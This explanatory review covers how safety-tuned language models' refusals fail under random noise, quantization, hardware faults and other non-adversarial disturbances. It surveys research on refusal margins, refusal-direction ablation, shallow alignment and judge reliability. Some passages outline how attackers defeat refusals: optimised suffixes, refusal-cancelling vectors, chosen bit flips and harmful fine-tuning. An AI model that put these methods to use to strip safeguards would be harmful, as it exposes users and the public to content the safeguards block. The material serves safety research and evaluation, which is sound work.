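# Failures of AI safety tuning under random noise, hardware faults and other non-adversarial disturbances

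## Safety tuning and the disturbances it meets

After a large language model has learned to predict ordinary text, its developers train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for a phishing email or instructions to build a weapon. This training is called safety alignment, safety fine-tuning or safety tuning. Its best-known weakness is the jailbreak, a prompt disguised or engineered so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse.

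A smaller line of research examines whether refusals also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (May 2025) added random noise to the internal computations of several openly available models, and harmful answers became more frequent. They write in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* that safety tuning "can fail even without adversarial prompts". Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, list further possible causes: rounding a model's numbers to save memory, noise in its stored parameters, hardware faults, and other changes that come after training. If this claim holds, a model's safety depends partly on the machines and settings used to run it. Kadadekar (2026) points out in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* that safety tests usually treat those as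 fixed.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. Each layer computes an adjustment from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next.

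A model's weights are stored numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every request. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew as it processes each text.

Whether a model refuses depends on the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Suppose that at the start of an answer to a harmful request, the token that opens "I can't help with that" scores 12 and the token that opens "Sure, here is" scores 9. The softmax makes the first token e^(12−9), or about 20, times as likely as the second. The gap of 3 is a simple version of the refusal margin, which is how far the model's score for refusing exceeds its score for complying.

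Pretraining on ordinary text does not reliably create this margin, because a model that has only learned to continue text will also continue harmful text. Developers create the margin in three main ways, often combined.

- In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers, refusals among them, and training raises the probability of those answers.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe on OpenAI's GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations, trained a reward model that gives each answer a single number, and then trained the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty at each token for drifting from the fine-tuned version. In a variant, another AI system supplies the feedback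 by applying written principles.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

All three adjust the same weights the model uses for everything else, rather than adding a separate component that lists forbidden subjects. Liu and colleagues describe the adjustments as fairly small. The model's activations encode its recognition that a request is harmful, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a clear signal of this at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Ordinary safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens of the answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

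Commercial services often add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. These filters can catch an answer the model should have refused to give. Most of the experiments on noise and faults test the model alone, so they don't measure how often the whole service fails.

### Plain requests and disguised ones

In most of these experiments, researchers still send the model harmful requests, but they word them plainly and disturb something other than the wording. The phrase "without adversarial prompts" can be misread to mean that models give dangerous answers to harmless requests.

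The jailbreak study *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) began with 100 harmful requests, each of which drew an explicit refusal when stated plainly. It combined every request with nine known disguises, such as a fictional story or a question in the past tense, to produce 900 prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, failed to refuse about half of them. A noise experiment instead disturbs the model and measures how many of the plain requests get through. The person asking may still have bad intentions, but needs no skill at getting around a refusal.

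### Where a disturbance enters, and whether anyone chose it

A disturbance can reach a model at six points: the prompt, the activations, the weights, the arithmetic, the random choice of tokens, or a later modification of the finished model. Its origin also matters. A random disturbance happens by chance, regardless of its effect on refusals. An incidental disturbance is a change somebody made on purpose for another reason, usually to reduce cost or make the model more useful. A worst-case disturbance is found by searching for whatever breaks the refusal. Random and incidental disturbances together make up the non-adversarial disturbances.

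| Where it enters | Random | Incidental | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A user makes typing errors | An operator packs several questions into one prompt | An attacker optimises a suffix until the refusal breaks |
| Activations | A researcher adds random noise | A developer adds a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts behaviour, to change the tone | An attacker adds a vector that cancels refusals |
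| Weights | Radiation flips a stored bit | A developer stores the weights with fewer bits (quantization) | An attacker selects which bits to flip |
| Arithmetic | A voltage dip corrupts one multiplication | A busy server groups more requests together, which alters the rounding | An attacker tampers with the hardware at a chosen moment |
| Sampling | An improbable token comes up | An operator raises the temperature, the setting that makes token choice more random | An attacker resends a request until one answer complies |
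| Later modification | None, since somebody always decides on it | A company fine-tunes the model on harmless documents | An attacker fine-tunes it on harmful answers |

The same physical event can be an accident or an attack. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) lists hardware faults, memory corruption and deliberate fault injection as causes of bit errors. A flipped bit is the same in each case, but an attacker can choose which bit to flip.

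Incidental changes are easy to overlook because people make them for good reasons. Companies put several questions into one prompt to save money, but *Safety in Batches?* (2026) found that refusals trained on single questions do not carry over directly to such prompts. Fine-tuning for a special task can remove safety behaviour even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues suspect that most well-intentioned developers do not know they are deploying a less safe model.

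Random and worst-case changes call for different statistics. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define a jailbreak as a search problem: find any prompt P for which a judge rules that the model's answer fulfils a harmful goal. One success settles the matter. For a random disturbance δ, drawn from some distribution D, the quantity of interest is a probability:

p = Pr(the judge finds the answer harmful), with δ drawn from D.

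Neither result can replace the other, because a successful attack may depend on one change among astronomically many, which chance would almost never produce, and a tiny p doesn't protect against somebody who searches for that change. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) applies the probabilistic approach of reliability engineering. Broadwater sends the same prompt many times, treats each answer as an independent trial and estimates how often trials fail. Independence is a convenient approximation, as Broadwater acknowledges, because answers from one service can share a cause of failure.

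The value of p also depends on D, which the researcher chooses in the laboratory. When researchers add Gaussian noise (random numbers that follow the bell curve), its direction is random, but they choose its size. The failure rate they measure at that size applies to a working data centre only if something there disturbs the model about as much. Most incidental changes have no distribution. For example, a quantized model has the same rounded weights every time it runs, so the natural test is to send the same requests to the original and quantized models and compare the results.

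### Request sets and rates

The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Many papers call it the attack success rate even where there is no attacker. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as an average,

rate = (1/N) Σ c(answerᵢ, behaviour),

where N is the number of test prompts and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer carries out the harmful behaviour and 0 if it does not. The formula leaves two large choices open: which requests to send, and what to use as c.

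Three sets of harmful requests recur in these studies. AdvBench has 520 prompts written by a language model, and many are repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 AdvBench prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text and 110 involve images. JailbreakBench has 100 requests and pairs each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business model with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. The sets overlap, since JailbreakBench took almost half its requests from earlier collections.

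The mix of subjects in the requests can change the compliance rate more than many disturbances do. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) recorded compliance of 14.7% on requests about trafficking and 85.7% on requests about surveillance. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model may generate can shift the rate by up to 30% when answers are scored by phrase matching. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens, while the default in JailbreakBench is 150. Raw rates are therefore generally not comparable across studies, though a before-and-after comparison within one study is still valid if the requests and settings stay the same.

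### Judges, and the trouble with gibberish

The judge is the model or rule that labels each answer. The oldest kind searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and records compliance if it finds none. This is tolerable when a model either apologises or helps, but noise also produces answers that do neither.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks a disturbed model for an email that tricks people into giving up their bank passwords, and the model writes, "The email bank of Tuesday is please, and account the river which seven seven password to." Phrase matching would count this as a harmful answer because it contains no apology, even though nobody could use it to steal anything.

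Other scoring rules treat the sentence differently. Under HarmBench's criteria an answer must be an unambiguous instance of the behaviour, so this one does not count. Souly and colleagues compute

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The invented answer is not a refusal, but it is neither specific nor convincing, and it scores (1 − 0) × (0 + 0) / 2 = 0. Broadwater has a separate label for gibberish and then counts gibberish as a failure along with harmful text, which is reasonable for a study of reliability but yields a number that is not a harmful compliance rate. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), incoherent answers leave the calculation altogether. Detecting them is hard too: in a pilot for that study, an automatic check flagged six answers, and the human annotators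 had called none of the six incoherent.

Phrase matching has done badly in audits. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts and added 100 harmless examples. Phrase matching agreed with the labels 56% of the time and marked 64% of the harmless answers as harmful. The language model Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, agreed with the labels 91% of the time. In a test closer to the problem of noise, Mazeika and colleagues gave judges random harmless paragraphs in place of answers, and phrase matching classified only 28% of them correctly.

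Liu and colleagues scored the same answers three ways, and the scores diverged widely under noise. For the undisturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the HarmBench classifier judged 10.7% of answers harmful, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged 8.3% harmful, and a check for refusal phrases found none in 13.3%. Under the strongest activation noise, the three rates were 23.3%, 62.7% and 56.0%. The increase ranged from about twofold to more than sevenfold, depending on the judge. Between the second-strongest noise level and the strongest, the HarmBench rate fell slightly while the other two rose steeply. The most likely explanation is that much of the extra "compliance" was broken text, which only the HarmBench classifier rejected.

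Strict judges can also miss real harm. Bin Safi gave eight language-model judges the same instructions and the same 900 answers, and the share they labelled as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The problem was with small judges, which tended to label harmful answers "evasive" when the harm came inside a story or a history lesson. On a second set of 900, one small judge never used the "comply" label and still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of answers, because most were plain refusals that any judge would get right. The prompts were disguised, so the error may be smaller for plain requests. But the judges also disagreed widely on garbled text, counting between 49 and 100 of 100 answers to encoded prompts as non-refusals.

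Judge errors matter most when the true effect is small. Kadadekar manually checked 63 cases in which an answer seemed to change when the server batched requests differently, and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were refusals that had only been reworded.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as a safety failure. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt at the harmful task, even if the resulting code does not run, because they want to separate a model's safety from its skill. Souly and colleagues measure whether the answer would help a criminal, and they found that jailbreaks that get past safety tuning tend to make the model less capable as well. The HarmBench standard is better for testing whether a disturbance breaks refusals, but an incompetent attempt should count for less when estimating the resulting danger.

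### Capability controls

A model that stops refusing under a disturbance may have stopped working in general. Researchers check for this with a capability control, an ordinary test, such as general-knowledge questions, run under the same disturbance. Liu and colleagues report average accuracy on eleven standard tasks, along with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Under the noise that made their three judges disagree, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 51.8% and perplexity rose from 8.3 to 22.3. Because the model had degraded generally, its rate of harmful answers cannot by itself show that safety tuning was more fragile than its other abilities.

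Kadadekar tests every serving condition on harmful requests and, as a control, on questions from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, then compares the share of labels that change in each group. This is fairer than comparing a drop in accuracy with a rise in harmful answers, because guessing alone scores about 25% on a four-option test, which limits how far accuracy can fall. The comparison is still imperfect because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while an answer to a harmful request can run to hundreds of tokens, any of which a disturbance might alter.

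## Why small random changes could undo a refusal

A model refuses when refusing scores higher than complying, so a disturbance that moves the scores far enough can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. How often random disturbances do this depends on how large they are compared with the gap between the two scores.

### The margin and the noise

Let m be the refusal margin on one request. Suppose that the software always picks the highest-scoring token, and that noise adds a random amount to the margin. This amount averages zero and follows the bell curve with standard deviation s. The refusal flips when the margin falls below zero, which has probability

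P(flip) = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Margin m | Noise s | m/s | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% |

When the margin is 2, halving the noise makes a flip about 700 times rarer. Researchers therefore can't take a failure rate measured under strong laboratory noise and scale it down in proportion to the milder noise of a data centre.

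Requests with small margins account for most of the average chance of a flip. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful requests have a margin of 2 and the other ten have a margin of 0.5. At s = 0.5, the average chance is 1.6%, and nearly all of it comes from the ten borderline requests. At s = 1, the average is 5.1%, and those ten still account for 60% of it. Two test sets can therefore give very different failure rates for the same model and noise.

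Researchers can estimate the margin without generating an answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) noticed that each model starts most of its refusals with one of a few tokens. They added up the probabilities of those tokens to get P, then computed log(P/(1−P)). If only two opening tokens were possible, this measure would equal the gap between their scores. Some requests seem to lie near the boundary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen found that for 18–28% of harmful requests, whether a model refused or complied depended on the random seed and temperature.

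The size of s depends on the model as well as on the noise. If independent noise with standard deviation σ enters each activation, then for small σ

s ≈ σ‖∇m‖,

where ∇m lists how fast the margin changes with each activation and ‖∇m‖ is the length of that list treated as a vector. A refusal can be fragile because its margin is small or because the margin is steep. Strong noise may also lower the average margin by some amount b, and the chance of a flip is then Φ(−(m−b)/s). With m = 2, s = 1 and b = 1, it rises from 2.3% to 16%.

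### Noise in the weights

For noise in the weights, researchers usually work with the loss, the number that training reduces. A low safety loss means that the model gives safe answers a high probability. Liu and colleagues define a robustness gap, the average rise in this loss when random noise disturbs the weights:

gap = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ).

Here θ is the list of all the weights, f is the safety loss, v is a list of independent standard normal numbers, ρ sets the size of the noise, and E is the average over v. For small ρ,

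f(θ + ρv) ≈ f(θ) + ρ v·∇f + (ρ²/2) vᵀHv,

where ∇f is the slope of the loss and H, the Hessian, is the table of its second derivatives, which describe how it curves. Noise goes up the slope as often as down it, so the slope term averages to zero. The curvature term averages to (ρ²/2) times the trace of H, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

A trained model is at a sharp solution if the curvature of the loss around it is large, and at a flat one if the curvature is small. For example, a single weight θ might have loss kθ²/2, where k is the curvature, and training might have brought θ to its best value, zero. Noise with ρ = 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.005 on average if k = 1 and by 0.5 if k = 100. A safety test without noise would not reveal this difference, because the loss is zero in both cases.

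Liu and colleagues suggest, based on the failures that noise causes, that safety tuning may end at a sharp solution. They also prove that a training step based on random perturbations can narrow the gap under certain assumptions. Showing that safety is unusually fragile would also require measuring the gap for ordinary text, since a model might be equally sharp for everything it does.

Sharpness matters differently to an attacker. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, approximate the highest loss that any change of length ρ or less can produce as

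f(θ) + ρ‖∇f‖ + (ρ²/2) λ,

where λ is the largest single curvature. (They restrict the change to the weights that matter most for safety.) The slope no longer cancels, because an attacker always goes uphill, and the sum of curvatures gives way to the maximum.

Suppose a model had 1,000 directions in its weights, one with curvature 100 and the rest with curvature 0.1. The average curvature would be about 0.2. At a minimum of the loss, the worst change would therefore do about 500 times as much damage as a typical random change of the same length.

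Yang and colleagues found a similar concentration in practice. They ranked neurons, the small computing units inside each layer, by how closely they matched a direction that predicts whether an answer is safe. Disturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss, while disturbing random sets of the same size contributed much less. A single random bit flip would usually miss these few neurons, but noise or rounding applied to every weight affects all of them.

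### Refusals that depend on their opening words

The margin and the robustness gap apply to any decision a model makes, including its answer to a quiz question. If refusals are more fragile than other behaviour, something must make their margins smaller or more sensitive to small changes. One proposed cause is shallow safety tuning, which mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The untuned version of the model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, that rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The untuned model had already learned from ordinary text that people who say "I cannot" seldom go on to provide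 what was asked for.

The researchers also gave tuned and untuned models the same prepared harmful answers and compared the probabilities for each next token. The probabilities differed most at the first few tokens. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer to tuned models, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more of the answer.

The training methods help to explain this. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin by complying and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, if a model reliably opens with a refusal, training has almost nothing to penalise later in the answer.

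If safety tuning is shallow, noise that changes the opening of a response from refusal to compliance can decide the whole answer. Suppose this change happens with probability p, and the model later returns to refusing with probability q. The chance of a harmful answer is p(1−q). If p = 2.3%, that chance is 2.3% when q = 0 and about 0.5% when q = 0.8.

Supplying a response's opening words shows what tends to follow when the opening flips from refusal to compliance, but not how often noise causes that flip. Noise may also produce an odd first word rather than a fluent "Sure, here is". *Steering Externalities* (2026) examined something closer to an accidental cause, and found that steering vectors made from harmless data, with aims such as cleaner formatting, lowered the probability of refusal openings.

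Later work revises the claim that safety tuning is shallow. The depth of tuning depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly tuning suppresses the tokens of harmful answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 after standard preference tuning and 9.0 after training in stages. Even the standard method had some effect well beyond the opening of an answer.

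A model may also still recognise harm after it has begun to comply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. The activations at those tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as the answers got longer. The answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. The link between recognising harm and refusing may therefore be the shallow part, rather than the recognition itself.

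### A refusal direction in the activations

Refusals might also be fragile because they depend on a small part of the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this for every layer and for each of the last few tokens of the prompt, then kept the difference that controlled refusals best. Its direction is called the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation vector x, they computed

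x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x),

where r̂ is a vector of length 1 along the refusal direction.

In 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing this component sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the physical benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Most other abilities hardly changed when the researchers built the removal into the weights. Llama-3 70B, for instance, scored 79.8% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. However, scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods with questions close to subjects that models refuse.

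So a model can lose its refusals and keep nearly everything else, but the researchers chose the change for that purpose. They also tested prompt suffixes on Qwen 1.8B. An engineered suffix almost erased the refusal direction from the activations, while random suffixes of the same length left it strong. That comparison covers only one small model and one engineered suffix.

Newer studies find more structure than a single direction:

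- According to the survey of earlier work in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal.
- *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as those for safety and those for lack of ability. Each had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.
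- *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified a series of ten refusal directions in Llama3-8B during repeated training. Jailbreak prompts weakened the first five by 10–58%. The last five barely appeared in the activations, perhaps because the model had come to encode refusal in a nonlinear way.

The single refusal direction may partly result from training on stock refusal phrases. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make removing one direction less effective. If so, shallow tuning and the refusal direction are not fully independent explanations.

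### Whether random noise would hit that direction

The cosine between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Many models with about 8 billion parameters use 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses the same reasoning to set a baseline, an average absolute cosine of about 0.011 expected by chance in 5,120 dimensions.

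Random noise therefore has only a small component along the refusal direction. If a random vector is three-quarters as long as the activation vector it disturbs, this component is typically about 1.2% of the activation's length. If the refusal component made up a fifth of the activation's length, cancelling it would require a cosine of about −0.27 between the noise and the refusal direction, which is 17 standard deviations from zero. Having several refusal directions changes little, since a random vector's component within a ten-dimensional space of them would typically be only about 5% of the vector's length.

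Yet random vectors do break some refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added them to the activations of several models, and harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%. They doubt that the vectors work by opposing the refusal direction, for two main reasons. Vectors with harmless meanings that broke refusals were nearly orthogonal to that direction. Random vectors also had much less effect when added in late layers, where a refusal signal should also be present.

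A third finding fits their view. A vector that broke one refusal usually failed on other requests. If it had worked by weakening a shared refusal direction, it should have made all refusals easier to break.

These results don't entirely rule out chance overlap. A slight overlap, such as a cosine of −0.03, would look close to zero but could still be enough to undo the refusal of a request already near the boundary. Korznikov and colleagues also averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same bomb-making request. On other requests, the averaged vectors succeeded about four times as often as ordinary random ones, though the gain varied greatly between models.

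Chance overlap with the refusal direction could produce a gain of this kind. If each of the 20 vectors had a cosine of −0.03 with that direction and they were otherwise unrelated, their average would have a cosine of about −0.13, because the unrelated parts largely cancel. The successful vectors seem to share something, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the refusal direction.

The main alternative explanation is that noise interferes with how the model builds up a refusal over many layers. Each layer transforms its input nonlinearly, so a disturbance perpendicular to the refusal direction in one layer can still change how strongly later layers express it. A cosine measured in a single layer does not capture this effect.

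Noise in early or middle layers could disturb a model's recognition of harm before a refusal signal has formed. Research on how that signal builds up makes this plausible. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found that activations for harmful prompts align more closely with the refusal direction from layer to layer, up to the layer where the researchers measured that direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that models recognise harm and carry out the refusal in different layers. Disturbed recognition would also explain why noise in late layers has less effect, although late noise has fewer layers left to affect anyway.

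Random noise can weaken the refusal signal nonlinearly because most transformers rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each layer processes it. Adding a perpendicular vector three-quarters as long as the original makes the total 1.25 times as long, so the refusal signal is 20% weaker after rescaling. If the perpendicular vector is twice as long as the original, the signal is 55% weaker. But every other signal in the original vector shrinks by the same proportion, so rescaling alone can't explain why refusals would fail before other abilities.

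### The floor effect

The starting rate can make refusals look more fragile than they are. Let h be the harmful compliance rate before a disturbance. Suppose the disturbance turns a share u of refusals into harmful answers and a share w of harmful answers into something harmless. Then

change in rate = (1 − h)u − hw.

At h = 0 the change equals u, which can't be negative. If u and w are both 5%, the rate rises from 0% to 5% or from 30% to 32%, but falls from 70% to 68%. The disturbance is equally likely to reverse either outcome, but in a well-tuned model it looks like a loss of safety. Every model in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments started at 0%, so the rate couldn't fall.

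Disturbances can also lower the rate of harmful answers in models that start with a higher one. Liu and colleagues found that undisturbed Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered 29.7% of harmful requests harmfully, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. The rate fell to 27.7% when the model's weights were rounded to four bits, and it didn't rise by any of the three judges' measures. Under strong weight noise it was 24.9%, but part of that fall was probably due to broken text, since perplexity nearly tripled and Llama Guard 3 classified more answers as unsafe.

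Engineered prompts often produce a high rate of harmful answers before any noise is added, and researchers have proposed noise as a defence against them. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) add random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt and combine the results as the model generates each token.

A rise in harmful answers alone therefore can't show that safety is especially fragile. Researchers also need to send harmless requests, preferably on the same topics, and count new refusals. If noise produces five more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and five more refusals per 100 harmless ones, the model has become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. If it produces five more harmful answers and no new refusals, the noise has probably made the model more likely to comply. Changes in how a server batches requests,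 for example, can turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals.

A capability control needs similar care, because the change in accuracy understates how many answers changed. Suppose a model answers 65% of four-option questions correctly, and noise switches 6% of its answers to another option at random. It loses 3.9 points on questions it had right and gains 0.7 on questions it had wrong, so accuracy falls by only 3.2 points. When a harmful compliance rate starts at zero, there are no harmful answers that noise could turn into refusals, so nothing offsets the new harmful answers. Comparing the rise in that rate with the fall in accuracy therefore makes safety look more fragile than it is. Counting every changed answer in both tests, as Kadadekar does, avoids this.

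## Experiments that add noise to activations

Researchers can test the margin argument directly by disturbing a model's activations and counting how many requests it still refuses. With an openly available model, a few lines of code can add numbers to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model runs. The weights and the wording of the request stay the same, but the later layers compute from the altered values.

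### Fresh noise and fixed vectors

Some researchers draw new noise for every token. If xᵢ is the activation vector at token i, the next layer receives

xᵢ + εᵢ,

where each εᵢ is a separate random vector. Others draw one random vector v before the model starts and add it at every token:

xᵢ + αv,

where α sets the strength. Both count as random noise, but they disturb a model in different ways.

Noise drawn independently for each token partly cancels when a transformer layer mixes information from many tokens. If a layer averages the vectors of 25 tokens with equal weight, the noise in the average is a fifth as large as the noise in each vector. A fixed vector added to every token doesn't cancel at all. Real layers weight some tokens much more than others, so independent noise cancels less in practice than in this example.

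Noise that is redrawn at every token can cause an error at any of them. If each token had a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a 200-token answer would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Errors also carry forward, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, found that when they added new random noise before every token, its effect on the model's predictions grew steadily over the answer.

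The two designs also differ when a user repeats a request. Fresh noise makes the refusal margin vary between runs. A refusal that fails in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs. A fixed vector shifts a given request's margin by the same amount in every run. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the refusal will therefore either hold every time or fail every time.

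Accidental faults resemble these designs only loosely. A soft error in one multiplication is momentary, so fresh noise is the closer model. But a soft error usually changes one or a few numbers, whereas Gaussian noise changes thousands slightly. A soft error's effect can also persist, because models save intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them when processing later ones.

A flipped bit in a stored weight remains until somebody reloads the model. If the flip changes the weight by δ, one number in the layer's output changes by δ times the input that weight multiplies. The size of this change varies with the input, but it lies along the same line at every token, so experiments that add a fixed vector are the better guide to lasting faults. Neither design can measure how often faults happen or how large they are in a working system.

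### Gaussian noise in several open models

Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz added Gaussian noise, which is normally redrawn each time a layer runs, to the activations of several open models. The noise increased harmful outputs by up to 27% (p < 0.001), and deeper safety tuning gave no extra protection. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, stayed largely intact.

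The 27% figure is hard to interpret because Shahani and colleagues don't say in their abstract whether it means percentage points or a relative increase. If a model's harmful compliance rate started at 10%, a rise of 27 percentage points would take it to 37%, while a relative increase of 27% would take it to 12.7%. The abstract also omits the baseline rates, the names of the models, the scale of the noise and the layers that received it. Since 27% is the largest rise they found, the typical rise was presumably smaller.

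A p-value below 0.001 means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is. A modest rise can meet that standard if the test is large enough, such as a rise from 5% to 9% with 1,000 requests in each condition.

The reasoning result serves as a fairly demanding capability control, because noise could spoil any step of the reasoning, although a model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. However, "largely intact" is imprecise, and the comparison needs the reasoning score at the noise level that produced the largest rise in harmful answers. Liu and colleagues found a less selective effect. With noise a tenth as large as the standard deviation of the activations, harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 10.7% to 25.7%, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 67.8% to 56.9%.

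The finding about deeper tuning could count against the theory that refusals are fragile because training affects only their opening words. The evidence would be much weaker if "deeper" means a larger amount of ordinary safety training rather than training that reaches later tokens.

### One random vector at a time

The experiments by Korznikov and colleagues are easier to interpret, because the details of the method are available. They drew random numbers from a bell curve and rescaled the resulting vector v to length 1. They then set its strength as

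α = cμ,

where μ is the average length of the activation vectors at the chosen layer and c is a coefficient. They added αv at that one layer, to every token of the request and the answer. The only exceptions were special tokens, such as the marker that opens a turn, because leaving those alone kept the text more coherent. The models always picked the highest-scoring token, so random sampling played no part in the results.

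These are large disturbances. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the activation, so adding it rotates the activation by about arctan(c). The rotation is about 27 degrees at c = 0.5, 37 degrees at 0.75, and 63 degrees at 2.

Korznikov and colleagues tested each model with 1,000 random vectors on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without a vector, the models complied with none of the requests. With a vector, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time on average and Qwen 2.5 7B 3.8%, according to the second version of the paper, from February 2026.

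Harmful answers were somewhat concentrated among certain vectors. For Llama, 387 of the 1,000 vectors broke at least five refusals, and for Qwen 313 did. If Llama's vectors had all been equally harmful and each refusal had failed independently, nearly half would have broken at least five. If a lasting fault acts like a fixed vector, the average rate of harmful answers may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on any one machine.

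The averages are also less precise than 100,000 answers would suggest, because the answers come from only 100 requests. Another collection could contain more or fewer borderline requests. The starting rate is uncertain too, since a model that gives no harmful answers to 100 requests could still have a true rate of up to about 3% on similar ones.

### Why the headline figures fell

In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, Korznikov and colleagues reported that random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. In the second version the range is 1% to 13%. The top of each range is the rate for a single category of request, not the average for a model. (The 27% in the first version also has no connection with the 27% that Shahani and colleagues found.)

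| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Llama: layer and coefficient | One-third of the way through, c = 2.0 | Halfway through, c = 0.75 |
| Llama: average harmful compliance | 17% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: layer and coefficient | One-third of the way through, c = 1.5 | Halfway through, c = 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: average harmful compliance | 10% | 3.8% |
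| Highest category | 27% (malware and hacking) | 13% (fraud and deception) |

The averages fell by more than half, but the disturbances were also much milder. Qwen 2.5 7B appears in both versions, and its vectors were only a third as long, relative to its activations, in the second as in the first. The Llama figures also come from different releases of the model. The lower averages mostly show how much the rate depends on the disturbance strength that the researchers choose. They don't suggest that the first result was an error or that models had become more robust.

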